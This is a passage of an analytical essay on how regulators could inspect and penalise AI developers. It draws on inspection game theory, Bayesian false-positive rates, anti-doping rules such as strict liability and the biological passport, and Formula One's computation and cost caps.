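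More frequent monitoring would close the gap, but Zou cites annual costs of about $41,000 for a site that measures daily, compared with $21,000 for one that measures every six days. Choosing the dates at random would keep most of the saving from less frequent monitoring. If an AI developer knows that inspectors will check the evaluations of its March release, it can run those properly and cut corners in April. A leaked inspection list would help it in the same way.

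The inspected party can also exploit gaps in the measurements. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method to detect whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air. Zou told Resources that the EPA's Acid Rain Program discourages this at power plants. If a plant's data are too incomplete, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest recent readings. An AI regulator could likewise treat missing test results as the model's worst recent score.

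A fixed number of inspections also helps the developer predict later ones from those already made. Suppose a body has one inspection to use over three testing periods, the developer can see when it is used, and being caught harms the developer as much as a successful breach would benefit it. Under von Stengel's formula, the body should inspect with probability one quarter in the first period. If it still has the inspection, it should use it with probability one third in the second period and with certainty in the third, so it saves the inspection for the final period half the time. In the version with a public commitment, the developer complies while an inspection remains and breaches in every period after the body has used it. A separate random draw for each release avoids this problem, because an inspection in March does not make one in April any less likely.

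### Choosing whom to inspect

Inspecting every release at the same random rate is fair and hard to manipulate, but it wastes inspections if some developers have much more to gain than others. Suppose a breach would earn the developer $5 million on 20 of 100 releases and $1 million on the other 80. With F at $20 million and d at 0.5, the body must inspect half of the high-gain releases and a tenth of the rest to deter breaches, which takes 18 inspections. A uniform rate high enough to deter every developer would take 50, and 20 inspections spread evenly would deter only the low-gain developers.

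This calculation assumes that the body can tell the two groups apart. A developer that makes a high-gain release look routine faces an expected loss of only $1 million for a $5 million gain. The body should therefore base its risk ratings on facts that are hard to disguise. Zou's results suggest that one good indicator is how close the last measurement came to a limit. An AI regulator could inspect more often when a model scores just below the level that would require extra safeguards. It should also keep a few purely random inspections to catch breaches that its ratings miss and to estimate how common breaches are.

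The best evidence on targeting comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants, and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants that officials chose themselves.

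Doubling the number of inspections had also changed how officials selected plants, so Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the two effects. They estimated that when the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though the experiment did not measure this difference directly. The regulator also had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

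An AI regulator may know even less at first, because it would have inspected few developers and might not know which signs point to a breach. It therefore has reason to begin with a larger share of random inspections and shift towards targeted ones as it learns. Officials who choose their own targets can spare companies they favour, so they should record their reasons for each choice.

### Inspecting past offenders more closely

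A company's record can guide inspections too. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington built a model of this to explain why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules even though regulators inspected rarely and seldom imposed heavy fines. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects firms in good standing, but moves any it catches breaking the rules into a strict group that it inspects far more often. Firms can return to good standing by passing inspections.

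Suppose a breach gains a developer $2 million per release, inspections find it 80 per cent of the time, and the law lets the inspecting body only take back the gain. Even if the body inspects every release, the developer still gains $400,000 on average from a breach, so inspection alone cannot deter it.

Suppose the body now inspects a quarter of the releases from developers in good standing and every release from those in the strict group. Each time a developer in the strict group passes an inspection, it has a 20 per cent chance of returning to good standing. A developer that breaches only while in good standing earns $1.6 million per release there and stays for five releases on average. It then complies in the strict group for another five on average, so its average profit is $800,000 per release.

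If the developer breaches in both groups, inspectors usually catch it again, and it stays in the strict group for 25 releases on average. Its average profit falls to $600,000, so it earns more by complying while under strict inspection. The body inspects about 63 per cent of releases, and the developer complies half the time. If the body inspected every release regardless of past conduct, the developer would never comply. The chance to return to good standing rewards compliance without any increase in fines.

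The method depends on developers caring about later releases. A company that expects one launch to decide its future will care little about closer inspection afterwards. A clean record may also just mean that inspectors missed earlier breaches, and a false positive would put an innocent developer in the strict group. US air regulation treats whole areas in a similar way. Zou notes that factories in counties that miss the air quality standard face more frequent inspections and larger fines.

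### Choosing what to check

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose a developer's procedure for testing models has 20 controls, such as confirming which version was tested or keeping a log of every attempt. One control is failing, and an inspector who checks it has an 80 per cent chance of noticing. If the inspector picks eight controls at random, the chance of picking the failing one is 40 per cent, so the chance of detecting the failure is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

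If the failure persists and the auditor draws a new random sample each time, the chance of finding it in three audits is 1 − 0.68^3, or about 69 per cent. The chance passes 95 per cent after eight audits. If the auditor checks the same eight controls every time, the chance of finding the failure in three audits is only about 40 per cent, because the auditor never checks the other 12.

The auditor could instead work through all 20 controls over three audits, checking eight, then eight, then the last four. This finds a persistent failure 80 per cent of the time, which is better than drawing at random. But a developer that is cheating can see which controls the auditor has already checked and breach those until the next round. Rotation therefore suits unnoticed honest mistakes, while catching deliberate breaches requires the auditor to choose at least part of each sample at random, so that a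 control checked last time can come up again.

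## Proving a breach without punishing the innocent

Suspicious evidence is not enough to prove a deniable breach, because the same kind of evidence also turns up at some developers that followed the rules. An enforcement body that acts on every suspicion will therefore punish some innocent developers, but if it waits for certainty, it will punish almost nobody.

### How far to trust a flag

Suppose a test of developers' records catches 60 per cent of releases that involve a breach and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant releases. If 100 of 1,000 releases involve a breach, the test flags 60 of them and 9 of the 900 compliant releases, so 60 of its 69 flags, or about 87 per cent, are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 releases involve a breach, the test flags 6 of them and about 10 of the 990 compliant releases, so only about 38 per cent of its flags are correct.

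The test is just as accurate in the second case, but there are more compliant releases for it to flag by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If a share q of cases involve a breach, and the test flags a share d of breaches and a share e of compliant cases, then:

chance that a flagged case is a breach = dq / (dq + e(1 − q))

When a body deters breaches well, q falls and each flag becomes weaker evidence. For 95 per cent of flags to be right when only 1 per cent of releases involve a breach, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 3,000 compliant releases.

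If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a release that fails both involves a breach about 97 per cent of the time, even when breaches are rare. But requiring a release to fail both tests catches only 36 per cent of breaches. And if a mislabelled file caused an error in the first test, it will probably cause the same error in the second, which then adds almost nothing.

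### How false positives weaken deterrence

False positives harm the developers that suffer them, and they also give every other developer less reason to comply, because complying no longer protects it. Let w be the chance that the body finds a compliant developer in breach. Complying then costs wF on average, while a breach earns g − pF. The developer complies only if:

g < (p − w)F

For the earlier breach, worth $2 million with a 5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $40 million if w is zero, $50 million if w is 1 per cent and $200 million if w is 4 per cent. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, a w of 1 per cent would raise the necessary penalty only from $4 million to $4.08 million. False positives therefore weaken deterrence most when breaches are hard to prove.

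The economist Ivan Png added wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals to Becker's model in 1986. In his version, one more of either weakens deterrence by the same amount. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) showed that wrongful convictions weaken it more if people dislike risk. Someone who complied pays the fine without having gained from a breach, so the same fine hurts more. The paper also reports two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from each other under different error rates. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so a special dislike of unjust punishment doesn't seem to explain it.

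Other economists have questioned whether false positives weaken deterrence. Isaac Ehrlich pointed out that onlookers may mistake a wrongful conviction for a correct one and feel more deterred. In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2006) distinguished mistakes about who committed an act from mistakes about whether anyone did. He argued that mistakes of identity have a small effect that could either raise or lower deterrence, because committing a crime doesn't remove the risk of being convicted of someone else's. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) disputed this in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*. Lando's objection matters little for AI developers, because an inspector usually knows whose model it is and can be wrong only about what the developer did.

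False positives can also discourage useful activity. A developer that runs and reports more tests than the rules require creates more records in which an inspector might wrongly see a breach, so it may do only the minimum.

### Andreoni's argument about heavy penalties

*Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) explains why severe penalties can make courts less willing to convict. A heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so a court that must be sure beyond reasonable doubt demands stronger evidence and convicts less often. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime, and Andreoni concludes that penalties should rise with the severity of the offence.

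*Criminal procedure*, a set of lecture notes from the Prague University of Economics and Business, works through the model. The deciding panel compares two possible mistakes. If P is the chance of guilt given the evidence, convicting causes an expected harm of (1 − P) times the harm of a wrongful conviction. Acquitting causes an expected harm of P times the harm of a wrongful acquittal. The panel convicts when the second is at least as large as the first, so it requires:

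P ≥ harm of wrongful conviction / (harm of wrongful conviction + harm of wrongful acquittal)

Suppose a panel counts a wrongful acquittal as a $10 million harm and a wrongful conviction as a harm equal to the fine. It then convicts if it is at least 50 per cent sure of guilt when the fine is $10 million, and at least 80 per cent sure when the fine is $40 million. If we assume for simplicity that the panel's certainty is evenly spread between 0 and 100 per cent, the larger fine cuts the chance of conviction from 50 to 20 per cent, so the expected fine rises only from $5 million to $8 million. However large the fine, the expected fine stays below $10 million.

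A larger fine deters less if the panel's worry about punishing the innocent grows faster than the fine. Suppose the panel weighs each mistake by the square of the harm. It then requires 50 per cent certainty for a $10 million fine, 80 per cent for $20 million and 94 per cent for $40 million. The expected loss from a breach falls from $5 million to $4 million to about $2.4 million. A $10 million fine would therefore deter a breach worth $3 million, but a $40 million fine would not.

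According to the notes, some range of penalties must backfire in this way if the panel dislikes risk more than the offender does. This doesn't show that any real penalty falls in that range. The effect should be weaker for fines than for prison, according to the notes, and a panel may worry less about fining a large company than about jailing a person.

The notes describe the theory as widely accepted but surprisingly little tested. They summarise David Bjerk's study of US laws that impose life sentences for a third violent felony. He found that prosecutors became about 8 per cent more likely to reduce such charges to a minor offence. Conviction rates at trial did not fall significantly, perhaps because the weaker cases no longer reached trial. *Criminal Deterrence in the Reduced Form* (Andreoni, 1995) re-examined an influential 1973 study by Ehrlich that had found large deterrent effects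 of penalties. These effects vanished once the model allowed penalties to change the probability of conviction.

*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) tested the argument on 144 people, mostly students. It paired each potential thief with a judge. The thief could take 2,400 points meant for a children's charity. In some rounds, even if the thief left the money alone, it had a 50 per cent chance of disappearing. A judge who saw the money was gone could impose a fine of either 1,200 or 3,600 points.

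Half of the judges said in advance how they would decide for every possible number of thieves among the 12 people in the room. If four had taken the money, missing money was equally likely to be stolen or lost. With the low fine, 18 of 34 judges were willing to punish at that level of doubt or higher, compared with 14 of 33 with the high fine. The larger fine significantly reduced punishment only when guilt was uncertain, and this weakened its deterrent effect. Feess and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe, in which the size of the sanction did not affect how often people punished.

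A legal system can limit the problem by reducing penalties when evidence is weaker. *Criminal procedure* describes another proposal by Lando of this kind. Suppose courts convict 100 people on DNA evidence, of whom 99 are guilty, and 100 on witness evidence, of whom 90 are guilty. If everyone gets four years, innocent people serve 44 years in total and guilty people serve 756. If DNA cases carry five years and witness cases three, the totals are 35 and 765. Total prison time is the same under both policies, but guilty people serve more of it under the second. Teichman (2018) describes a framework in which legislators create special offences that need less proof and carry smaller penalties.

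### How anti-doping rules remove denials

Anti-doping rules also define offences that are easier to prove, but these offences carry heavy penalties. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports federations and national agencies apply. The Code imposes strict liability, so an athlete whose sample contains a prohibited substance commits a violation even if they took it unknowingly. Intent and fault still affect the ban, which can be four years for deliberate doping. An athlete who proves they were not at fault can avoid a ban.

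Strict liability puts the risk of error on athletes who cannot explain a positive test. Suppose 80 of 100 positive tests come from deliberate doping and 20 from contamination, and half of the contaminated athletes can trace the source. Under strict liability, the agency would ban 80 cheats and 10 innocent athletes. If it had to prove intent and could do so in a quarter of the deliberate cases, it would ban 20 cheats and no innocent athletes.

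The agency must prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, which means more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An athlete who has to prove an innocent explanation must do so only on a balance of probability. The Code attaches no percentages to these standards. A flag that is right 87 per cent of the time would meet the balance of probability but leave reasonable doubt, and panels might disagree on whether it met the standard of comfortable satisfaction. That standard stops athletes from winning by raising a remote possibility. It matters most when there is no positive test and the case rests on witnesses or unusual blood values.

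Athletes could also avoid tests by being out when the tester calls. Those in the highest-risk groups must therefore name one hour of every day when they will be available, as *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* explains. Three missed tests or failures to file this information within 12 months count as a violation, so athletes can't keep using bad luck as an excuse. Suppose an honest athlete misses 5 per cent of visits and a cheat misses 40 per cent. If each gets ten visits in a year, the honest athlete has about a 1 per cent chance of missing three or more, and the cheat about an 83 per cent chance. Single failures are common, and Germany's national agency recorded 294 in 2025, compared with 73 possible doping violations, according to Sport1's *NADA-Bericht* (2026).

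Anti-doping agencies can store samples and retest them for up to ten years, so an athlete who passes the original test may still be caught by a method that did not exist at the time. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed more than a hundred athletes. If the original test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a substance and a later method has an independent 20 per cent chance, the combined chance is 24 per cent. But a penalty that arrives eight years later may deter less, and it can come after the athlete has retired.

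Some athletes have naturally unusual blood, which used to be a good excuse for an abnormal reading. The Athlete Biological Passport, introduced in 2009, weakens this excuse by comparing athletes with their own past values. Suppose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, averages 150 grams per litre across athletes, with a standard deviation of 10. One athlete's own readings average 140, with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 158 is unremarkable for athletes in general, but it is 4.5 standard deviations above her average.

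The passport also flags some clean athletes. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of flagging a clean athlete, one who gives ten readings a year has an almost 10 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Altitude training and illness can also change blood values, so experts review suspicious profiles before an agency brings a case. AthleticsAfrica's *WADA highlights recent Athlete Biological Passport use wins*, which carries WADA's own account, reports that agencies can also use passports to send testers quickly, while a substance is still detectable. In 2017 a laboratory in Cologne used passports to uncover many cases of swapped urine samples in weightlifting, because the substitute samples did not match the athletes' profiles.

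### Positive tests and estimates of doping

Despite these rules, few tests are positive. In 2023 laboratories analysed 288,865 samples and found prohibited substances or signs of their use in 0.80 per cent, up from 0.77 per cent in 2022, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year* notes that the number of samples rose by another 3.2 per cent in 2024. Rates differ widely between countries. India's agency collected 7,113 samples in 2024, and 260 of them, or about 3.7 per cent, were positive (Reuters, 2025). UK Anti-Doping had five positive results from 2,151 tests in the last three months of 2025, or about 0.2 per cent.

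A positive doping test is not always a violation. Of the 73 possible violations in Germany in 2025, 27 involved athletes with medical permission, 16 turned out not to be violations, 25 led to sanctions and five were still open. The Sports Examiner reports that WADA counted 2,301 positive findings and 2,005 sanctions worldwide in 2023.

Surveys suggest that far more athletes dope than test positive. In 2018 the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues published a survey of 2,167 athletes at two 2011 events, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games. They estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review of blood doping, compares these estimates with the official tests at the two events, of which only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent respectively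 were positive.

The survey used randomised response, which hides each person's answer but lets researchers estimate the total. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the original version, in which respondents secretly roll a die to determine whether they respond to "I have used doping substances" or its opposite. Ulrich's survey used a version that mixes the doping question with a harmless one. Suppose two-thirds of athletes, chosen at random, get the doping question and the rest get a question that half of people answer with "yes". If 20 per cent of athletes dope and everyone answers honestly, 30 per cent will say yes (2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 50). Researchers can work backwards from the 30 per cent to the 20 per cent without knowing which question anyone answered.

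This works only if people follow the instructions. If a quarter of them tick an answer at random, the share of "yes" answers rises to 35 per cent, and the estimate rises from 20 to 27.5 per cent. Dopers who still deny doping lower the estimate. A meta-analysis cited in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* found that, on sensitive subjects, randomised response gives more valid estimates than direct questions, but any particular estimate can still be wrong.

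Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, revisited the estimates for the same two events using another method, the single sample count, and got lower figures. Athletes see several harmless questions and one about doping, and report only how many they would answer "yes" to. If there are four harmless questions, each with a 50 per cent chance of a "yes", the average total without doping would be 2, so an average of 2.2 implies that 20 per cent dope. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, compared the two methods, and the true prevalence remains in dispute.

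The survey asked about a whole year and all banned substances and methods, while a test finds only what is still detectable that day. A test caught about one doper in 87 at the World Championships and one in 16 at the Pan-Arab Games, assuming that every positive test came from an athlete who had doped and that the tested athletes resembled those surveyed. If only 10 per cent of athletes at the World Championships had doped, a test would have caught one in 20. For an athlete facing a single test, Becker's condition would then require a loss at least 20 times the gain from doping, although elite athletes usually face several tests a year.

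### Two contamination cases

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a domestic competition. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had ingested it in contaminated food from a hotel kitchen, where investigators had found traces of the drug. The agency imposed no suspensions and published nothing, and the World Anti-Doping Agency did not appeal. Several of the swimmers later won medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD revealed the case only in April 2024.

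The 23 positive tests are not independent evidence of 23 decisions to dope, because a contaminated kitchen or a team doctor who gave everyone the same drug could explain them all. Low concentrations are consistent with contamination, but also with a drug that has almost left the body. The traces in the kitchen supported contamination, but investigators found them weeks later and never established how the drug got there.

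Strict liability should have made much of this argument unnecessary. Under the usual procedure, the agency would have recorded violations, suspended the swimmers provisionally, and then considered whether they were at fault. Instead, it decided there had been no violations. It also kept the case secret, so the public could not check the explanation it had accepted. Eric Cottier, a Swiss former prosecutor whom WADA asked to review its conduct, found no sign of bias towards China and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable.

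The tennis player Jannik Sinner's case followed the normal procedure more closely. He tested positive twice in March 2024 for tiny amounts of clostebol, an anabolic steroid. He said his physiotherapist had treated a cut on his own finger with a spray containing the drug and then massaged him without gloves. An independent tribunal accepted this explanation and found no fault, so Sinner received no ban, though he lost his prize money and ranking points from one tournament. WADA also accepted the explanation but held him responsible for his staff's negligence, so it appealed and asked for a ban of one to two years. In February 2025 the two sides settled on a three-month ban.

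Under strict liability, nobody had to prove what Sinner intended, so the violation was easy to establish. The dispute was over how much he was at fault, and proposed bans ranged from nothing to two years even though the facts were accepted. Sinner's defence also depended on tracing the source of the banned substance. An equally innocent athlete who could not remember a massage, or could not pay experts to test the explanation, might have been banned for years.

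### Changes in the 2027 Code

WADA's revised Code, approved in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia. Strict liability remains, but athletes will have more ways to reduce a ban. The current Code has a special rule for contaminated products, such as supplements with undeclared ingredients. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* explains that the new version refers to a "Contaminated Source" instead, because athletes can be accidentally exposed in various ways. This change makes innocent explanations easier to accept, but it may also give cheats more explanations to try.

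Other changes respond to the Chinese case. WADA's *Summary of Major Changes*, which describes an earlier draft, lists the addition of an Independent Review Expert, which implements one of Cottier's main recommendations. Sport Resolutions' *WADA shares final drafts of the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* reports a provision against undue limits on testing by bodies other than an athlete's own national agency. Outside testing makes it harder for a national agency to protect its own athletes.

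AIPS Asia lists more flexible sanctions and wider appeal rights for athletes among the changes presented in Busan, where WADA adopted the Code. Agencies will also need consent before publishing cases in which the athlete was not at fault. This protects innocent athletes' reputations but makes it harder for outsiders to check decisions like the one on the Chinese swimmers.

### Applying these methods to AI developers

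Strict liability suits AI rules when a record can show whether a developer broke them. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from a model file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. A rule could make it a breach to release a model whose hash differs from that of the tested version. The developer could not avoid a finding of breach by arguing that the changes were immaterial, though it could still argue for a smaller penalty. Harmless changes, such as converting the file to another format, would also break this rule, but the enforcement body could approve them in advance, much as anti-doping agencies grant medical exemptions. Strict liability would help less with a vague duty to test "adequately".

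An AI regulator could also adapt the whereabouts rule. Developers would register large training runs and name staff who could give inspectors access at short notice. Because one missing log might be an accident, the regulator could count three in a year as a breach. The limit should depend on how often honest developers lose logs, just as the limit for missed drug tests should depend on how often clean athletes miss them.

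Storage may work even better for models than for urine samples. A stored checkpoint does not decay, and testers can copy it and run new evaluations on it as often as they like. If a developer made a weak effort to find a dangerous capability, testers with better methods could find that capability two years later. The developer would have to protect the stored copies from theft and keep its training records and the software needed to run the copies.

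A version of the athlete biological passport for AI developers would be less reliable than the original. An inspector could look for a model whose dangerous-skills score fell by 8 points while its general abilities improved. But developers change their models on purpose and release only a few major ones a year, whereas biology limits how much an athlete's blood can vary. A surprising score would justify an inspection, as an anomaly found by a statistical screen of financial data might, but would prove little by itself.

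The main obstacle to proving a breach is that developers create their own records. In doping control, an officer watches the athlete provide the sample, and a drug can leave traces in the body even if nobody records its use. An AI developer can run ten tests and log only five. If it files a hash of the log with the regulator, the regulator can later check that the log hasn't been altered since filing, but not that it was complete. To get evidence closer to a urine sample, the regulator would need independent records of computer use or its own staff present during the test.

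Finding a banned item in training data is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than finding a banned drug in an athlete's body. Public test questions circulate on websites, and a developer that collects text from the web may pick them up without noticing. A rule that treated every such question as a breach would catch many careful developers. Strict liability would be fairer for questions that an outside evaluator had kept secret, because a developer would have far fewer innocent ways to acquire them.

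## Enforcing limits on spending, testing and computation

An input limit can provide the kind of record that strict liability requires. It caps how much of a resource, such as money, testing time or computation, someone may use, whereas a rule on results restricts what they may produce with it. For example, a law could limit the training compute of any model to 10^26 FLOP, or ban the release of any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills.

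An inspector can meter computation while a training run is under way, without having to argue about whether testers tried hard enough. But a developer with better methods will get a more capable model from the same computation. Developers close to the limit also have a reason to do part of the work where nobody meters it. Formula One has faced these problems for years, because it caps the computation teams may use to design their cars.

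### How Formula One meters simulation

The shape of a racing car determines how much the air slows it and presses it onto the track. Teams test new shapes on scale models in wind tunnels and with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates airflow on a computer. The FIA, the sport's governing body, limits both kinds of testing in *Section F* (2026), the part of its rulebook that covers teams' operations.

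A simulation is restricted if it gives a team any information about the flow of gases on a Formula One car. A team cannot avoid the limit by simulating the car at a different scale or in a liquid, or by having someone else run the simulation. The rule covers contractors, associated companies and any outsider that runs simulations for its own purposes and later gives the team the results. The limit does not cover flows inside the engine.

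In each testing period, a team may simulate a limited number of new car shapes. Changing the ride height, the steering angle or certain wing flaps does not count as a new shape, but almost any other change does. Adjusting the conditions at the edge of the simulation to imitate a different shape also counts as a new shape.

The team may also use only a certain amount of computation, which it calculates from the number of processor cores, the running time in seconds and the clock speed in gigahertz:

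allocation unit hours = cores × seconds × clock speed / 3,600

A simulation that occupies 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for ten hours therefore uses 30,000 units. The calculation uses the highest clock speed the processors could reach in the mode the team used, and it includes time the cores spend passing messages to each other. It counts all the capacity a team occupies, even if the team's software wastes half of it, so the FIA does not have to measure how efficiently the software runs.

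Teams must declare the computers they use, including their location, processor model, number of cores and clock speed. They may not run any part of the flow calculation on other hardware. For now they must use ordinary processors, but the FIA intends to allow graphics processors, the chips AI developers mostly use, from 2028.

The computation limit covers only the calculation of the flow, not preparing a simulation or analysing its results. The rules treat machine learning on those results as analysis, so teams have a reason to use it to get more out of simulations they have already run.

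### A smaller allowance for the champion

The year has six testing periods of about eight to ten weeks each. A team's allowance depends on its position in the constructors' championship, and higher-placed teams are allowed less testing. The team's final position in the previous year sets its allowance for the first three periods, and its position at the end of the third period sets it for the last three.

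| Championship position | Share of baseline | Wind tunnel runs | New simulated shapes | Computation (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 368 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

The seventh-placed team could run 200 of the ten-hour simulations in the example above, and the champion could run 140. If the seventh-placed team used all 2,000 of its shapes, each could run for only an hour on the same 1,000 cores. The sliding scale is meant to keep the racing close, but it also means that the champion probably gains most from an extra run, because it has the smallest allowance.

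### Reports, inspections and tenfold cuts

Article F4.6 of the rules sets out what teams must report and what the FIA may inspect. Within 14 days of the end of each period, a team must report its wind tunnel runs and simulations in a fixed format, with a description of each new shape. It must store the complete surface of every simulated car for at least 24 months and link it to the results, so an inspector can check which shape produced them. It must also record an image at the start of every wind tunnel run, with the time to the second. The FIA may inspect these images at any time, and it arranges independent inspections of both kinds of testing from time to time.

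Some simulations do not count towards the limits, such as those run to improve the software using a shape more than 30 months old. Teams must still run them on declared computers, with rare exceptions, and store the surfaces, so inspectors can check work that a team claims is exempt.

A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowance. In the FIA's example, a team makes 325 wind tunnel runs when the limit is 320, so it may make only 270 in the next period. If a run is worth the same in both periods, the team gains five runs and risks losing 50. By Becker's condition, the breach is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. If the extra runs come before the first race and are worth three times as much as later ones, the threshold rises to 30 per cent.

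Because the penalty is lost testing time, the FIA does not need to put a price on a run, and a wealthy owner cannot pay to avoid the penalty. But losing the same number of runs hurts some teams more than others. Fifty runs are 22 per cent of the champion's allowance and 14 per cent of the last-placed team's.

Engine manufacturers face stricter record-keeping rules. They must monitor their test benches with hardware and software that the FIA has approved, and photograph each bench every ten minutes. When the FIA introduced new engines for 2026, it counted work on the older engines towards the same limit unless the manufacturer could show that it was solely for the older ones.

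### Policing the ban on early work

The FIA also used its testing records to enforce a ban on aerodynamic work on the 2026 cars before January 2025. Motor Sport Magazine's *F1's 2026 development ban* quotes Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's director for single-seater racing, on how this worked. An auditor could choose a run from a team's list, such as "Run 10053", and ask for its data. A logger in each wind tunnel continuously measured the wind speed, so auditors knew when a run had taken place and could look at the photograph of the model. Auditors also visited factories without notice. They paid most attention to wind tunnels that several teams shared, because those teams could in theory pool their data.

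Tombazis also thought too many people would have to know about an illicit programme for it to stay secret. Staff leave for rival teams, and several past cases began with whistleblowers. He considered the ban one of the easier rules to police.

Tombazis's reasons apply mainly to major breaches. A 2026 car looks different from a 2024 car in a photograph, and a full programme would involve a large part of the factory. An engineer who tested one idea for 2026 on a part that also fitted the current car would be much harder to catch. The FIA also could not stop people thinking about the new rules or sketching designs. He was describing his own organisation's methods before the ban had ended, so the interview cannot show whether every team obeyed it.

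### The cost cap

Formula One has limited teams' spending since 2021. The FIA's *Section D* (2026), the financial part of the rulebook, sets the basic cap for 2026 at $215 million, plus $1.8 million for every race beyond 24. The cap excludes many costs, including marketing, property, and pay for drivers and the three other highest earners. A team can therefore exceed the cap by putting a cost in the wrong category, without hiding any spending.

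Each team files an annual return. Williams paid a $25,000 fine for missing the first deadline, in March 2022, according to Autosport's *Williams F1 team fined for financial rules procedure breach* (2022). The team's ultimate owner and four senior people, including the chief financial officer and the technical director, must sign declarations that the return is accurate. The team is strictly liable for breaches caused by its staff's actions. It must keep its accounts and emails for five reporting periods.

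The rules make it harder for a team to invent an excuse after a breach. A team that is unsure how to classify a cost can ask the FIA in advance, and the FIA sends a summary of its answer to every other team. A team that never asked will find it harder to claim that it misread the rule. Once the FIA has notified a team of an apparent breach, the team cannot lower its total with new estimates or subjective judgements.

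Primary Ignition's *Williams signs FIA accepted breach agreement on 23 November* (2026) explains how penalties depend on the size of the overspend. Overspending by less than 5 per cent is a minor breach, which can lead to a fine, a minor sporting penalty or both. Overspending by more than 5 per cent is a material breach, which must go before a panel of judges. If the panel confirms the breach, the team loses championship points. At the basic 2026 cap, the dividing line is an overspend of $10.75 million. A team that overspends by 5.1 per cent therefore has a strong reason to dispute how the FIA classified the last 0.2 per cent of that spending.

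The FIA can settle a minor overspend or a reporting error through an accepted breach agreement. The team admits the breach, confirms that it has disclosed everything, accepts the penalty, pays the FIA's costs and gives up its right to appeal. The FIA then publishes a summary. This avoids a hearing, but it also means nobody tests the evidence in public.

### Red Bull's overspend in 2021

Max Verstappen of Red Bull won the 2021 Formula One drivers' championship by overtaking Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes on the final lap of the season. Red Bull reported costs of £114.3 million for that year, £3.7 million under the cap of £118 million. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), the team had wrongly excluded or adjusted costs of £5.6 million. Correcting these errors put the team £1,864,000, or 1.6 per cent, over the cap.

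The settlement lists 13 errors in costs such as catering, bonuses, social security contributions, travel and spare parts. Red Bull had also failed to correctly claim a tax credit of £1.4 million. The FIA acknowledged that, with the credit, the overspend would have been £432,652, or 0.37 per cent. It found no evidence that the team had acted dishonestly or concealed anything, and noted that this was the first full year of a very complex set of rules.

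Red Bull paid a $7 million fine and the FIA's costs, and its aerodynamic testing allowance fell by 10 per cent for 12 months. For a champion, this meant a drop from 70 to 63 per cent of the baseline. Under the 2026 limits, the same cut would reduce a champion's allowance from 224 wind tunnel runs per period to 202, and from 4.2 million units of computation to 3.78 million.

The fine was roughly three times the overspend. But the current cap excludes such fines, so a team whose owner can afford one does not have to spend less on its car. The cut in testing, by contrast, affects the car directly.

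Red Bull kept its results, and its rivals had reason to complain. Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Bull hit with 7m fine and reduced aero testing* (2022) cites Hamilton's claim that he could have been champion if Mercedes had been able to spend another £300,000 on car development. Red Bull overspent by more than that, even after accounting for the tax credit.

Money that a team saves on catering can go into making its car faster. If Red Bull had counted all its costs correctly, it would have had to save £1.9 million somewhere, perhaps on development. Nobody can establish what it would have cut, so nobody can say whether the overspend affected the championship.

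### Later settlements

Most later cases involved reporting errors by companies that had stayed under a cap. The FIA (2024) announced agreements with Alpine and Honda over breaches of a separate cap on engine manufacturers. Aston Martin failed to submit signed accounts for 2024 but received no penalty, because the circumstances were exceptional, as Reuters reported in *Motor racing-Aston Martin escape sanctions after 'very minor' F1 cost cap breach* (2025).

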